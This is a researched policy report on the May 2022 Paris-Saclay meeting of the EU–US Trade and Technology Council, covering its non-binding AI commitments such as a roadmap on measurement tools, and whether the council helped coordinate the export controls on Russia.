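# The EU–US Trade and Technology Council's Paris-Saclay meeting of May 2022 and its AI commitments

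## The Trade and Technology Council and the meeting at Paris-Saclay

The Trade and Technology Council (TTC) is a forum where the European Union and the United States discuss trade and technology. Their leaders launched it in June 2021 and gave it no power to make binding agreements. Its co-chairs, senior politicians from both sides, held their second ministerial meeting on 15 and 16 May 2022 at Paris-Saclay, a cluster of universities and laboratories south-west of Paris. They issued a 48-page joint statement on subjects ranging from semiconductor shortages to Russian disinformation. On artificial intelligence (AI), they announced plans for a joint roadmap on tools for evaluating AI systems and managing their risks, along with several smaller projects.

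At the time, the EU was writing a law on AI while the US was writing voluntary guidance. Companies selling AI products in both markets could expect to deal with the law and the guidance, so a shared way of testing those products had some practical appeal. How much the TTC could do to create one depended on what kind of body it was.

### Origin and legal character

The idea for the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) came from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which also drafts its laws. The Commission's *A new EU-US agenda for global change* (2020), a policy paper published that December, a month after Joe Biden won the US presidential election, proposed a council to lower trade barriers, make standards and rules for new technologies compatible, and protect critical supply chains. It also proposed a separate and more ambitious "Transatlantic AI Agreement" to serve as a model for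 regional and global standards. The joint statements from the TTC's first two meetings contain no such agreement.

US President Joe Biden, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and European Council President Charles Michel established the TTC at their summit in June 2021, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2022). Its five co-chairs were Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai for the US, and Commission Executive Vice-Presidents Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis for the EU.

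Between ministerial meetings, officials do the technical work in ten working groups. These deal with technology standards; climate and clean technology; secure supply chains; the security and competitiveness of information and communication technology and services; data governance and technology platforms; the misuse of technology against security and human rights; export controls; investment screening; small and medium-sized firms' access to digital tools; and global trade challenges. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's research arm, US agencies and Commission departments chair the groups and cooperate through dialogue, information exchange and coordination on particular issues.

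AI had no group of its own. The co-chairs initially gave AI standards to the first group. They asked the sixth, on misuse of technology, to address social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and collaborate on projects for "trustworthy AI", the TTC's term for systems that are reliable, safe and respectful of human rights and democratic values. By May 2022 officials had formed an AI sub-group within the first group to keep this work in one place.

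None of these bodies could change a law. The European Parliament's *MEPs welcome EU-US cooperation in the Trade and Technology Council* reports that, after the first meeting, Vestager told MEPs the TTC was there to coordinate approaches and would not harmonise EU and US legislation. It also reports that Dombrovskis said the TTC would not lead to a new trade agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024) notes that Congress had no formal role in approving what the TTC produced.

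*Legal convergence through soft law*, by the law professor Fahey (2024), treats the TTC as soft law, the legal term for political commitments between governments that no court can enforce. Such arrangements are quick to set up because nobody has to ratify them, but a later government can let them lapse without a vote. Fahey has also pointed out that the European Parliament can veto many formal agreements with other countries, so the EU may bypass the Parliament's influence when it uses informal ones instead.

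### What the first meeting had said on AI

The co-chairs first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. In an annex on AI to their joint statement, the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council (2021) acknowledged that AI could bring large benefits but carried risks if people developed it carelessly or misused it. The two sides opposed social scoring systems that violate rights and said they were concerned that authoritarian governments were piloting such systems for social control. They also endorsed a risk-based approach, in which the requirements for an AI system depend on the harm it could do.

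The two sides were more guarded about each other's policies. The US "notes" the Commission's proposed AI law, and the EU "notes" the American work on a risk management framework. In diplomatic texts, to "note" something is to acknowledge that it exists without approving it.

The annex ends with four areas of cooperation. The two sides would continue to apply the AI principles they already shared, and they would "discuss measurement and evaluation tools" for technical aspects of trustworthiness, such as accuracy and bias reduction. They would look for joint projects, including work on AI techniques that protect privacy. They would also carry out an economic study of AI's effects on employment, wages and the spread of job opportunities. Most of what the ministers announced on AI in May 2022 grew out of this list. The biggest change was that the plan to discuss measurement tools became a plan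 to write a joint roadmap for them.

### Two approaches to AI in May 2022

The shared principles came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2019, was the first set of AI principles agreed among governments. It contains five principles for those who build and run AI systems: AI should benefit people and the planet; it should respect human rights, fairness and democratic values; it should be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results; it should be robust, secure and safe; and those responsible for it should be accountable. The EU and the US had both endorsed the text, but it is not legally binding, and its terms are broad enough that governments can accept all of them and still regulate AI very differently.

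The EU had chosen to legislate, and in April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would sort AI uses by risk. It would ban a few uses, including social scoring by public authorities. A longer list of "high-risk" uses, in areas such as hiring, credit, education, policing and border control, would remain legal under strict conditions. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider would have to set up a process for managing risks, check the quality of the training data, document the design, build in logging and human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. The system would then have to pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets these requirements. The most serious breaches could bring fines of up to 30 million euros or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. In May 2022 the Act was not yet law, because the European Parliament and the member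 states' governments, who had to agree on a final text, were each still working out a position.

The US had no bill of comparable scope close to passage. Congress had instead told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, to draw up a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published a first draft in March 2022. The draft described four functions for any organisation that builds or uses AI: mapping a system's context and the risks that arise there, measuring those risks, managing them, and governing the whole process through clear policies and responsibilities. Organisations could adopt all, part or none of the framework without penalty from NIST. The White House's science office had announced plans for an "AI Bill of Rights" in October 2021 but had not yet published it when the ministers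 met.

Both sides could call their approach risk-based, but under the EU proposal legislators would decide in advance which uses counted as high-risk, while the NIST draft would leave each organisation to judge the risks of its own system in its own setting.

The two approaches had more in common at the technical level. To show a European assessor that a system is accurate and robust, a provider needs an accepted way to measure those qualities, and an American firm would need the same for the "measure" function in NIST's draft. The Commission's proposal also left much of the detail to technical standards, and a provider that followed the official European standards would be legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirements. Common methods of measurement could therefore make the two systems more interoperable, or better able to work together, even if the EU relied on law and the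 US on guidance. This helps explain why the TTC handled AI mainly through its group on standards.

### The meeting of 15 and 16 May

France hosted the meeting as holder of the rotating six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, in which the member states' ministers sit. The French trade minister, Franck Riester, had said in February that the TTC might meet in France in May, according to Agence Europe's *Next meeting of Trade and Technology Council expected to take place*.

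The Office of the US Trade Representative published the programme in its *Week Ahead Guidance for the Week of May 15, 2022* (2022). On Sunday evening the co-chairs were to attend a welcome at a château west of Paris with Riester, Foreign Minister Jean-Yves Le Drian and Economy Minister Bruno Le Maire, then a working dinner. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, was to join them. Monday's sessions were at the École normale supérieure in Saclay. The co-chairs would begin on strategic priorities at 8.30, turn to the working groups' topics behind closed doors, meet outside stakeholders at 11.45 and hold a press conference at 1.30. They would have a little over three hours that day for their own talks. The same day, Vestager, Dombrovskis and Jose Fernandez, the US under-secretary of state for economic growth, also visited C2N, a nanotechnology laboratory at Paris-Saclay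 (C2N, 2022).

Blinken attended only on the Sunday. He met Le Drian before the dinner (U.S. Department of State, *Secretary Blinken's Meeting with French Foreign Minister Le Drian*, 2022). By Monday morning he was in Abu Dhabi to offer condolences on the death of the president of the United Arab Emirates (Forster, *US secretary of state arrives in Abu Dhabi to offer condolences*, 2022). His departure may well be why the Commerce Department's copy of the joint statement omits him from the list of co-chairs, although the White House and EU copies include him.

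### Drafting the joint statement

Officials had settled nearly all of the 48-page text before the ministers met for three hours of talks. On 2 February the Commission told the member states' ambassadors in Brussels that it planned a joint statement with the US. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement with the United States of America* (2022), a procedural note dated 7 February, concerns authorisation to negotiate "a non-binding instrument". The EU side had therefore decided on the text's legal status more than two months before the first leaked draft.

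That draft was dated 22 April. The Brussels news service Agence Europe reported in *EU-US Trade and Technology Council is crucial in current war context* that the Commission had written it and that several European sources expected Washington to object to parts of it. In one passage the two sides promised to "refrain from taking any unilateral measures against each other". In another they affirmed that trade between them posed no threat to either side's national security. That subject was still sensitive because Donald Trump had used national security in 2018 to justify tariffs on European steel and aluminium. Some member states had asked for more on China and on reform of the World Trade Organization. The draft was due to go back to the ambassadors on 4 May.

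The two sides agreed on a text on 12 May, and Agence Europe's *EU and Washington compromise on joint statement* describes what had changed. They had dropped the pledge against unilateral measures. They now promised to reduce only "unnecessary" barriers to trade, rather than barriers in general, and only to "strive to" prevent new ones. On national security, they now spoke of exchanging information about their approaches to shared or individual risks. One European source explained that the wording must not create a legal problem for the US, which still had measures in force under Section 232, the law behind Trump's tariffs. The passages on unfair trade practices and coercion did not name China, although some member states had wanted them to.

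The published statement kept these changes. In it, the two sides also call each other "trustworthy and reliable" partners in trade and technology, and security partners as well, which reads like a gentler replacement for the line on national security. Bermingham's *EU-US trade and tech negotiators meet in Paris* reported from the city that officials were still fine-tuning the text on the Sunday.

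None of the disagreements in these reports concerned AI. US officials listed the AI roadmap among the expected outcomes on the White House press call before the meeting. AI was probably one of the easier parts of the negotiation, though news reports about leaked drafts might have missed a quiet argument between technical experts.

The *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), which the co-chairs issued on 16 May, is a political statement of 23 numbered paragraphs, with ten annexes for the working groups. In it, the two sides "intend", "plan" and "aim" to do things, and they "look forward to working together" on the AI roadmap. In firmer passages, they are "committed" or they "resolve" to act. Treaty drafters use "shall" to create a duty, and drafters of non-binding texts avoid the word. The numbered paragraphs contain no procedure for ratification or for settling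 disputes, and the only deadline in them is a plan to meet again in the United States before the end of 2022.

In the final paragraph, 23, the two sides repeat the reservation they had made in Pittsburgh that their partnership operates "in full respect of the regulatory autonomy" of each. For AI, this meant that the European Parliament and the member states could still rewrite the AI Act, and NIST could revise its draft, whatever the roadmap turned out to contain.

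## What the joint statement promised on AI

The co-chairs set out their AI plans twice in the joint statement, briefly in paragraphs 10, 19 and 20 and at greater length in paragraphs 7 to 15 of Annex I, which covers the work of the technology standards group. There the Trade and Technology Council made, across both versions, seven commitments specific enough for an outsider to check later. The two sides set no test of success for any of them, so the last column of the table is an inference from the wording.

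| Commitment | Verb used | Deadline | What would count as delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint roadmap on evaluation and measurement tools | "intend to develop" | Draft due at the next ministerial meeting | A published plan listing the tools and who will work on them |
| Shared hub of metrics and methods | "are working to develop" | None | A collection of measures from both sides that people can consult |
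| Interoperable terminology | "intend to work on" | None | A list of terms with definitions that both sides accept |
| Expert exchange on the OECD Recommendation | "intend to undertake" | None | A meeting where experts compare their governments' AI policies |
| Study of AI and the workforce | "are preparing" | None | A published study with a US-led case on recruitment and an EU-led case on logistics and warehousing |
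| Project on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) | "intend to identify" | Launch due by the next ministerial meeting | A named project under way, after a joint workshop |
| Work on social scoring | "identify and oppose" | None | The Commission's survey of social scoring worldwide, and a joint account of the risks |

Paragraph 10 contains a looser promise to exchange information on AI research and "explore opportunities for collaboration", which almost any meeting between research officials would satisfy.

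Paragraph 19 of the joint statement describes the AI work a little more favorably than the annex does. In it, the co-chairs list that work among the "key outcomes" since Pittsburgh, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Establishes Economic and Technology Policies & Initiatives* (2022), a fact sheet on the meeting, also counts the roadmap as an outcome. But the only finished item on AI was the new sub-group, and the roadmap did not yet exist. According to paragraph 19, the sub-group "is working to develop" it, while in the annex the two sides only "intend" to. Paragraph 19 also describes the sub-group as developing a project on privacy-enhancing technologies, though the annex shows that officials had not yet chosen one.

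The deadlines for the roadmap and the privacy project both depended on the next ministerial meeting, which the co-chairs planned to hold before the end of 2022. Postponing the meeting could delay both. NIST planned a second draft of the American framework for the summer or autumn of 2022 and the final version for January 2023, so a draft roadmap delivered on schedule might arrive only weeks before the framework was final.

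### The smaller projects

At the expert exchange, each side would tell the other how it was putting the OECD principles into practice. The annex names four initiatives for discussion: the EU AI Act, the AI-related rights in a planned European declaration on digital rights, the US AI Bill of Rights and the NIST framework. The two sides wrote of sharing information on the "implementation" of these initiatives, but none was final in May 2022, so in practice the experts would be comparing drafts. That could be more useful than comparing finished texts, because each government could still change its own.

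The workforce study was already on the Pittsburgh list, and the annex describes how it would be done. Experts would survey the existing research, then write two case studies using quantitative data and, where possible, interviews. The US would lead the case study on recruitment services, and the EU would lead the one on logistics and warehousing. Both fields overlap with the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which classes software for hiring people, assigning their tasks and monitoring their work as high-risk. The study, however, was about AI's effect on jobs and pay, and the annex does not link its findings to regulation.

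Privacy-enhancing technologies let people analyse data while limiting what the analysis reveals about individuals. Several hospitals can train a model together without pooling their patients' records, for example, and a statistics office can add random noise to its tables so that nobody can pick out one household. Officials had discussed how mature these techniques were and now planned a workshop to help choose a joint project. The annex gives no sector, data set or budget for the project.

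The only work already under way on social scoring was a survey, ordered by the Commission, of where and in what forms it existed around the world. The two sides would use the survey to develop a "common understanding" of such systems, their risks and "possible mitigation steps". This commitment is milder than the ban in the Commission's proposed AI Act. In the joint statement, the two sides oppose only "rights-violating" systems, without defining the term. The US could therefore agree to it without promising a ban of its own.

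### How the roadmap would work

The annex describes the roadmap in two sentences. The roadmap would cover "evaluation and measurement tools for trustworthy AI and risk management" and include the views of civil society, academics and companies, and a draft would be ready for the next ministerial meeting. The reasoning behind it is in the surrounding paragraphs, which describe work on terminology, measures and ways of managing risk.

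The work on terms would cover technical characteristics, such as accuracy and robustness, and socio-technical ones, such as safety, which depend on people and settings as well as on software. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the first draft of the American guidance, makes the same division and also classes safety as socio-technical. The division in the annex probably comes from that draft.

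Differences in vocabulary could cause trouble. NIST's draft has one heading for robustness and another for "resilience or ML security" (ML is machine learning). Article 15 of the Commission's proposal would require high-risk systems to be "resilient" both to errors and faults and to deliberate attacks. An American company might therefore give a European assessor a resilience report that covered only attacks and lacked the tests for errors and faults.

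Once the two sides agree on what a term means, they can agree on how to measure it. For robustness, they would need to settle which disturbances a tester applies to a system and how the tester records the loss of accuracy. The shared hub would hold such metrics and methods, which both the EU and US approaches could use. Article 9 of the European Commission's proposal would require providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 15 would require them to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, but the proposal does not supply the metrics. NIST wanted its framework to offer definitions and metrics, and designed it to be "law- and regulation-agnostic" so that organisations could use it under whatever laws applied to them.

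A company could then run one set of tests and use the results in both markets. This is what "interoperable" means in practice. The two sides use the word in the annex to describe both their terminology and their approaches to managing risk.

Interoperable rules need not be identical. Two countries can agree on how to measure a car's speed, or how to convert miles into kilometres, and still set different speed limits and fines. In the AI paragraphs, the two sides never promise identical rules. They do not even promise "convergence", a word they use elsewhere in the statement for their methods of screening foreign investment.

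The roadmap was modest, but sensible for a body that could not change either side's law. It could save companies some duplicate testing and give regulators a clearer idea of what a test result meant. It could also fail early, because people who disagree about what fairness requires often disagree about how to measure it.

### What the text left open

The annex does not settle who decides which risks are acceptable. Under Article 9 of the Commission's proposal, a provider must reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk "is judged acceptable", but the article does not specify who judges. In practice the provider would decide first, and a national authority could later disagree. NIST's draft sets no risk thresholds and leaves them to system owners, organisations, industries, communities or regulators. A common metric would show how large a risk was, but all these parties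 could still disagree about whether to accept it.

The annex also does not oblige anyone to use the tools. No paragraph commits the Commission to accepting a test from the shared hub as proof of compliance, or a US agency to asking for one. In paragraph 20 the co-chairs do describe the roadmap as "in support of standards and regulations", which suggests that they hoped regulators would adopt it.

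The vaguest part, and perhaps the most important, is how the work would reach the standards bodies. Even a good metric would not carry the legal presumption of compliance attached to official European standards if it stayed in the hub. It would have to be included in one of those standards, which independent organisations write. The two sides promised only to coordinate with these organisations "as appropriate", so that the TTC's results "could inform" their work. They named no committee, timetable or procedure for submitting a proposal.

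Those standards have taken much longer than the Commission planned. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

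### An illustration: screening job applications

A hypothetical example shows how far the roadmap could reach. Suppose an employer's CV-screening software shortlists 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives a selection ratio of 0.6, where 1 would mean equal rates.

Another tester could describe the same result as a gap of 20 percentage points. Software that shortlisted 90% of one group and 70% of the other would have the same gap, but a ratio of about 0.78. A tester who looked only at qualified applicants might find no disparity. If 60 people in the first group and 36 in the second are qualified, and everyone on the shortlist is qualified, then the software has picked five-sixths of the qualified applicants in each group.

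Sample size matters too. With 100 applicants in each group, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.42 to 0.86, so the true disparity could be severe or fairly small. With 1,000 in each group and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.54 and 0.67.

Through the roadmap, officials and experts could agree on a name for the measure, a formula, a rule for who counts as an applicant and a way of reporting uncertainty. They could also advise on when to use the selection ratio and when to compare qualified applicants instead. An American software company could then show the same test report to a customer in Ohio and an assessor in Germany, and both would interpret a result of 0.6 the same way.

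The EU proposal and the NIST draft would still differ on whether companies have a legal duty to measure the disparity. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)*, a working paper that reproduces the Commission's proposal, lists software for "screening or filtering applications" among the high-risk uses. The Commission said it was worried that such systems could perpetuate historical discrimination, for example against women, disabled people or people of certain ethnic origins. The provider would have to examine its data for possible biases, test the system before selling it, and tell customers how it performs for the groups of people they will use it on. Under the NIST draft, a company could decide not to measure the disparity at all.

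The two sides would also keep their own ways of setting a threshold. The proposal's articles on risk management, data and accuracy set no minimum selection ratio, so a provider would have to set its own thresholds before testing unless a European standard supplied them. NIST left thresholds open as well, but US federal hiring guidelines have since 1978 generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.6 is well below that threshold, which a technical roadmap could not have changed.

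The consequences of a bad result would differ even more. If a European authority found that the system broke the rules, it would order the provider to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The European Commission proposed its highest fines for breaking the rules on data, and fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of the others. The ratio of 0.6 could lead an authority to ask whether the provider had examined its data properly, though the ratio would not itself be a breach. NIST could not impose penalties, and although it recognises in its draft that some risks are serious enough to raise the question of whether anyone should deploy a system at all, it leaves that decision to others.

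The ratio is also hard to compute because the tester has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and EU law gives special protection to data on ethnicity and disability. Article 10 of the proposal would let providers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as encryption. A project on privacy-enhancing technologies could have addressed this problem, but the annex does not connect it with the work on bias.

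Recruitment software stayed on the high-risk list when the AI Act became law. European Commission guidance places systems that evaluate job candidates under the same point of the list. According to European Parliament Research, the rules for these uses will apply from 2 December 2027.

### The risks the two sides named

The AI paragraphs focus on bias, accuracy, robustness, safety, human rights, social scoring and the effects on workers. Most of these risks arise when somebody uses a particular system on particular people, as in the hiring example. They suit a measurement programme because a tester can compare two groups or count errors.

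The two sides do not discuss catastrophic risk, such as AI helping someone to build a weapon of mass destruction or escaping human control, or mention the most capable models as a category. Such models were not yet a central subject for either side's regulators. The Commission had proposed to regulate AI mainly by its use, and the Council of the EU and the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later. NIST came closest in its draft, where it remarked that some risks may be latent now and grow as AI systems evolve. It also warned that poorly understood risks are hard to measure, so even a roadmap that covered catastrophic risk might have included few tests for it in 2022.

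### The text as evidence

The joint statement is good evidence of what the EU and the US wanted from each other on AI. Paragraph 20 lists tasks for the working groups to do before the next meeting, and the roadmap comes first. It also has one of only two deadlines in the AI paragraphs. Both sides were willing to say publicly that compatible measurement was worth their officials' time.

The joint statement is weak evidence that the work would get done. Its AI paragraphs contain no budget, and they specify which side would lead only for the two workforce case studies and the Commission's survey. Officials could have dropped the hub or the terminology without missing a deadline or breaking a rule.

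## What the working groups reported, and the effect of Russia's invasion of Ukraine

The standards group was one of ten that reported to the ministers, and most of them had more plans than results. By 16 May 2022 the groups had finished four main pieces of work: an arrangement for sharing information on technical standards, a task force on financing secure networks abroad, some webinars and a guide for small firms, and restrictions on exports to Russia and Belarus, which alone changed what companies could legally do.

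### Finished work

The standards group produced the Strategic Standardisation Information mechanism, which officials put into effect on the day of the meeting by signing an administrative arrangement. The mechanism is little more than a contact point on each side. The contacts would tell each other about new work in international standards bodies and discuss a joint response if a proposal threatened the two sides' interests or values. The group had also settled the scope of joint work on 3D printing and on high-powered chargers for heavy vehicles. *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy* (2025), a paper from the French think tank Institut Montaigne that draws on interviews in Brussels, reports that the two sides later adopted a common standard for charging trucks and buses. Participants widely regarded the standard as one of the TTC's most successful outcomes.

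The group on information and communication technology had launched its task force to help finance digital networks in third countries, provided the money did not go to "high-risk" suppliers. The annex names no company, but Western governments mostly used the phrase for Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei. In May the task force had no project to announce. By December the two sides had an initiative to support digital infrastructure in Jamaica and Kenya, according to *Strengthening US–EU cooperation on trade and technology* (Schneider-Petsinger, 2022), a briefing paper for the London think tank Chatham House.

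The group on small firms had completed more of its programme than most other groups, though the programme was modest. The EU led a webinar on cybersecurity in January, and the US led one on digital skills in March. The group then published a guide with the lessons from the cybersecurity webinar.

### Plans

The early-warning system for semiconductor shortages was still a plan, although the U.S. Department of Commerce listed it among the meeting's "key outcomes". Chip shipments had risen by about 40% between early 2020 and the third quarter of 2021 but still fell short of demand. Officials intended to run a two-month pilot, meeting every two weeks to compare the risks each side had identified separately, after which the chairs "may" recommend a permanent arrangement. The pilot did lead to a lasting system. Institut Montaigne reports that it proved valuable for monitoring the markets in gallium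 and germanium, two materials used in chipmaking. One European official said the Commission had learned more from the US than from Europe's own companies, because US law can force firms to share such information.

Both sides were also preparing large subsidies for chip factories and worried about outbidding each other. They intended to share the purpose, form and amount of each subsidy and, if possible, the recipient's name, but they set no limit on what either could spend. The European Policy Centre's *Searching for economic security in an age of confrontation* (2022), a set of comments from the Brussels think tank, describes the language on subsidy races as among the most concrete in the statement but finds little substance in the other supply-chain promises.

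The plans for online platforms were vaguer. Researchers who want to study how platforms spread harmful content depend on data that the companies share voluntarily. The two sides intended to "advance modalities" for giving researchers access, but did not say whether that meant a law, a code of practice or something else. They would also "either encourage or require" companies to be more open about content moderation. This wording fits both the EU's planned legislation and the lack of an American equivalent. According to Institut Montaigne, the working group's early meetings were often tense because the American participants saw the EU's platform laws mainly as trade barriers.

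The group on information and communication technology proposed to "work towards a common vision and roadmap" for 6G, the mobile networks expected around 2030, so even the first document was still to be written.

The remaining four groups had mostly exchanged information:

- The climate group had begun comparing methods for calculating a product's carbon footprint and planned to align technical guidelines for government-funded vehicle chargers.
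- The group on misuse of technology had co-hosted a United Nations event on threats to women who defend human rights, and planned joint research on internet shutdowns.
- The investment screening group had discussed case studies of foreign investments that might threaten security and was considering a practical exercise for late 2022.
- The trade group had exchanged lists of the tools each side could use against unfair trade practices, and announced a dialogue with unions and businesses that would first meet that summer.

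### Where the war enters the text

Russia's invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February 2022, about five months after the Pittsburgh meeting. The German broadcaster DW described its global consequences as the one overarching topic in Paris. The co-chairs open the joint statement by condemning the invasion, promising to help rebuild Ukraine's economy and accusing Russia of using disinformation to hide war crimes.

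Some of the working groups' plans were direct responses to the war. The largest was a framework for cooperation on "information integrity" in a crisis. Officials from both sides would share information about online threats and coordinate their approaches to the platforms. One early task would be to counter false claims in third countries about why food supplies had been disrupted. The two sides could use the framework again in a later crisis. In May 2022, however, they only "propose[d]" it and said they "intend to set up" its first part.

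The group on misuse of technology added a separate statement on internet shutdowns, in which the EU and US condemn Russia for cutting connections in Ukraine and for blocking social media and news sites at home. They could do little about either from outside, and the group's plans consist of research, diplomacy and work towards a response mechanism.

In other areas the war made existing problems worse. The supply-chain group had been working on minerals, solar panels and chips since Pittsburgh, and most of its examples of dangerous dependence concern China. *Ukraine in the spotlight of the Trade and Technology Council (TTC)*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, notes that the war threatened supplies of Ukrainian wheat and of gases and minerals for chipmaking. World food prices had reached a record in March, and the trade group planned a new dialogue on diversifying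 trade in farm goods and fertilisers. The two sides also wrote that they had taken "concrete and rapid steps" to open their markets to Ukraine and planned to identify further measures.

US officials did not want the focus on Russia to look like a shift away from China. Mayer Brown's *US-EU Trade And Technology Council Meets, Discussion Focuses On Russia And China* (2022), a law firm's summary, quotes them as saying they could deal with the effects of the war while continuing the work on China. They also said they were closely watching China's Covid lockdowns, which were disrupting supplies of chips and other products.

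Russia and Ukraine do not appear in the annexes on standards, climate and small firms. The AI plans are in the standards annex and would probably have been much the same without the war. The European Policy Centre likewise thought the war had affected the scope of the AI work less directly than the scope of the work on export controls or supply chains.

### What the two sides jointly banned

Export controls forbid the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. By May the EU and the US had both banned, with limited exceptions, three kinds of exports to Russia and Belarus. The first was dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, already controlled under international agreements. The second was other advanced technology that could help an army, including some electronics, lasers, sensors and aircraft equipment. The third was any item, whether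 or not it was on a control list, destined for military users and the companies supplying Russia's war industry.

Kendler (2022), a senior US export-control official, explains in the speech *Keynote Remarks of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that for the export controls on Russia, the US Commerce Department chose 52 categories of product that it had previously controlled on its own, and its partners adopted the list. The department also applied its "foreign direct product" rules to a whole country for the first time. Under these rules, goods made abroad can fall under US export law if the factory uses certain American tools or software. A European factory with American machinery could therefore have needed permission from Washington to sell to Russia. The US exempted countries that applied substantially similar controls, which gave European governments a practical reason to match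 the American ones.

The US also needed their help. Kendler said the US supplied only about 5% of Russia's imports, while the US and its partners together supplied about half.

The two sides' measures differed in places. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Timeline of EU US and G7 sanctions against Russia* (2023) notes that the US banned all new investment in Russia, whereas the EU banned it only in mining, quarrying and energy. The US also stopped importing Russian oil, coal and liquefied gas, while the EU, which depended far more on Russian supplies, was still buying gas.

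### Did the TTC make the sanctions possible?

In paragraph 3 of the joint statement, the co-chairs call the foundation they had laid through the TTC "indispensable" to cooperation on export controls and sanctions. Annex VII, from the export control group itself, is more modest, describing the process as "facilitated on the margins" of the group, particularly on technical questions. That wording could mean that the same officials talked before and after their formal meetings, which would still be a real contribution, but it does not suggest that the group ran the process.

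The group was also very new. It held its first public event in October 2021, and the US side was still collecting comments on its priorities until 14 January 2022, according to *U.S.-EU TTC*, a web page of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls. Around that time, officials consolidated a work programme on licensing practices, sensitive technologies and help for other countries, starting in the Western Balkans. The annex's summary of the programme refers to "destinations of concern" but does not name Russia. The US issued its new export rule on 24 February, the day of the invasion, and the EU adopted its own restrictions the next day.

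Frances Burwell, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, thought the group's main contribution was to introduce people to each other. She wrote in the Atlantic Council's *Russian aggression brings EU and US together on trade and tech* (2022) that the two sides could organise the controls quickly because the group "had already brought key experts together". The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Main EU and US export controls on trade with Russia* (2022) gives the same explanation.

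Interviews by Institut Montaigne help explain why a few months of contact could matter. Officials in Brussels recalled that five years earlier such cooperation had been little more than "grabbing coffee on the sidelines of a Wassenaar meeting". The Wassenaar Arrangement is a forum in which some forty countries, including Russia, agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. When formal consultations between the EU and the US began in 2018, Washington was reluctant to take part because the member states, not the Commission, license exports in Europe. The TTC's export control group partly addressed that problem by including national representatives, the only one of the ten working groups to do so. These are the recollections of people who worked on the TTC, speaking three years later, but they make it plausible that the group provided useful cooperation where there had been very little.

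Officials who had worked on the TTC were naturally keen to give it credit. Inside U.S. Trade's *EU ambassador* reported that the EU's ambassador in Washington called the alliance built there "critical" to the export controls. The European Commission's *Summary Report* says the group's co-chairs told companies much the same.

Other accounts credit leaders' offices and direct talks. According to *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine* (Boak, 2022), an Associated Press report from March 2022, President Biden sent a US team to Brussels in February, and meetings in four European capitals often lasted six hours. Some European governments hesitated to give up several billion dollars of annual sales. When the talks stalled, US negotiators put Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on the phone. Everyone agreed before the invasion, and Raimondo said the threat of an imminent attack had driven them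 to agree. The report does not mention the TTC, although Raimondo was one of the council's co-chairs.

The White House dealt directly with the Commission president's office. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Emily Horne* (2022) records a video call on 10 February in which National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan and Bjoern Seibert, Ursula von der Leyen's head of cabinet, coordinated details of financial sanctions and export controls. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, von der Leyen and Seibert worked with Washington on the sanctions before the invasion.

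In his Senate testimony, *Statement by Daleep Singh*, the former White House official Singh (2023) describes the sanctions as the product of intense collaboration with the EU, the Group of Seven (G7) large wealthy democracies and others. Much of the response lay outside the export control group's field. Withholding technology was only one of five ways of putting pressure on Russia that Singh lists. Another was financial, and included freezing about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves. Boak reports that US officials did not raise that measure with allies at first, for fear that Russia would move the money, so the TTC can hardly have helped prepare it.

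The strongest evidence against calling the TTC "indispensable" is that Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, which are outside it, also joined the export controls. Kendler said US officials had negotiated with them remotely. The German research institute SWP counts 37 countries that joined the US and describes the coalition as working "outside of any formal arrangement".

The TTC did visibly influence one part of the rules, the exemption for partner countries. At the TTC's October event, companies had complained that the reach of US export law into Europe discouraged European firms from working with American ones. Kendler said officials had these comments and the TTC's goals in mind when they wrote the exemption. Kendler also said the crisis had "jump-started" the TTC's work.

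The TTC probably helped the EU arrange its part of the export controls more quickly and easily. It is much less likely that the controls would have failed without it, since the threat of war and the pressure from leaders would have remained. Schneider-Petsinger's statement that the TTC facilitated "some of that cooperation" seems about right.

### What this meant for the AI work

The export control group was responding to an emergency, which made governments accept sacrifices they would normally have resisted. Officials had to agree on what to ban, but they already had the legal power to ban it. The US could act under its Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the EU could extend the sanctions it had imposed on Russia since 2014.

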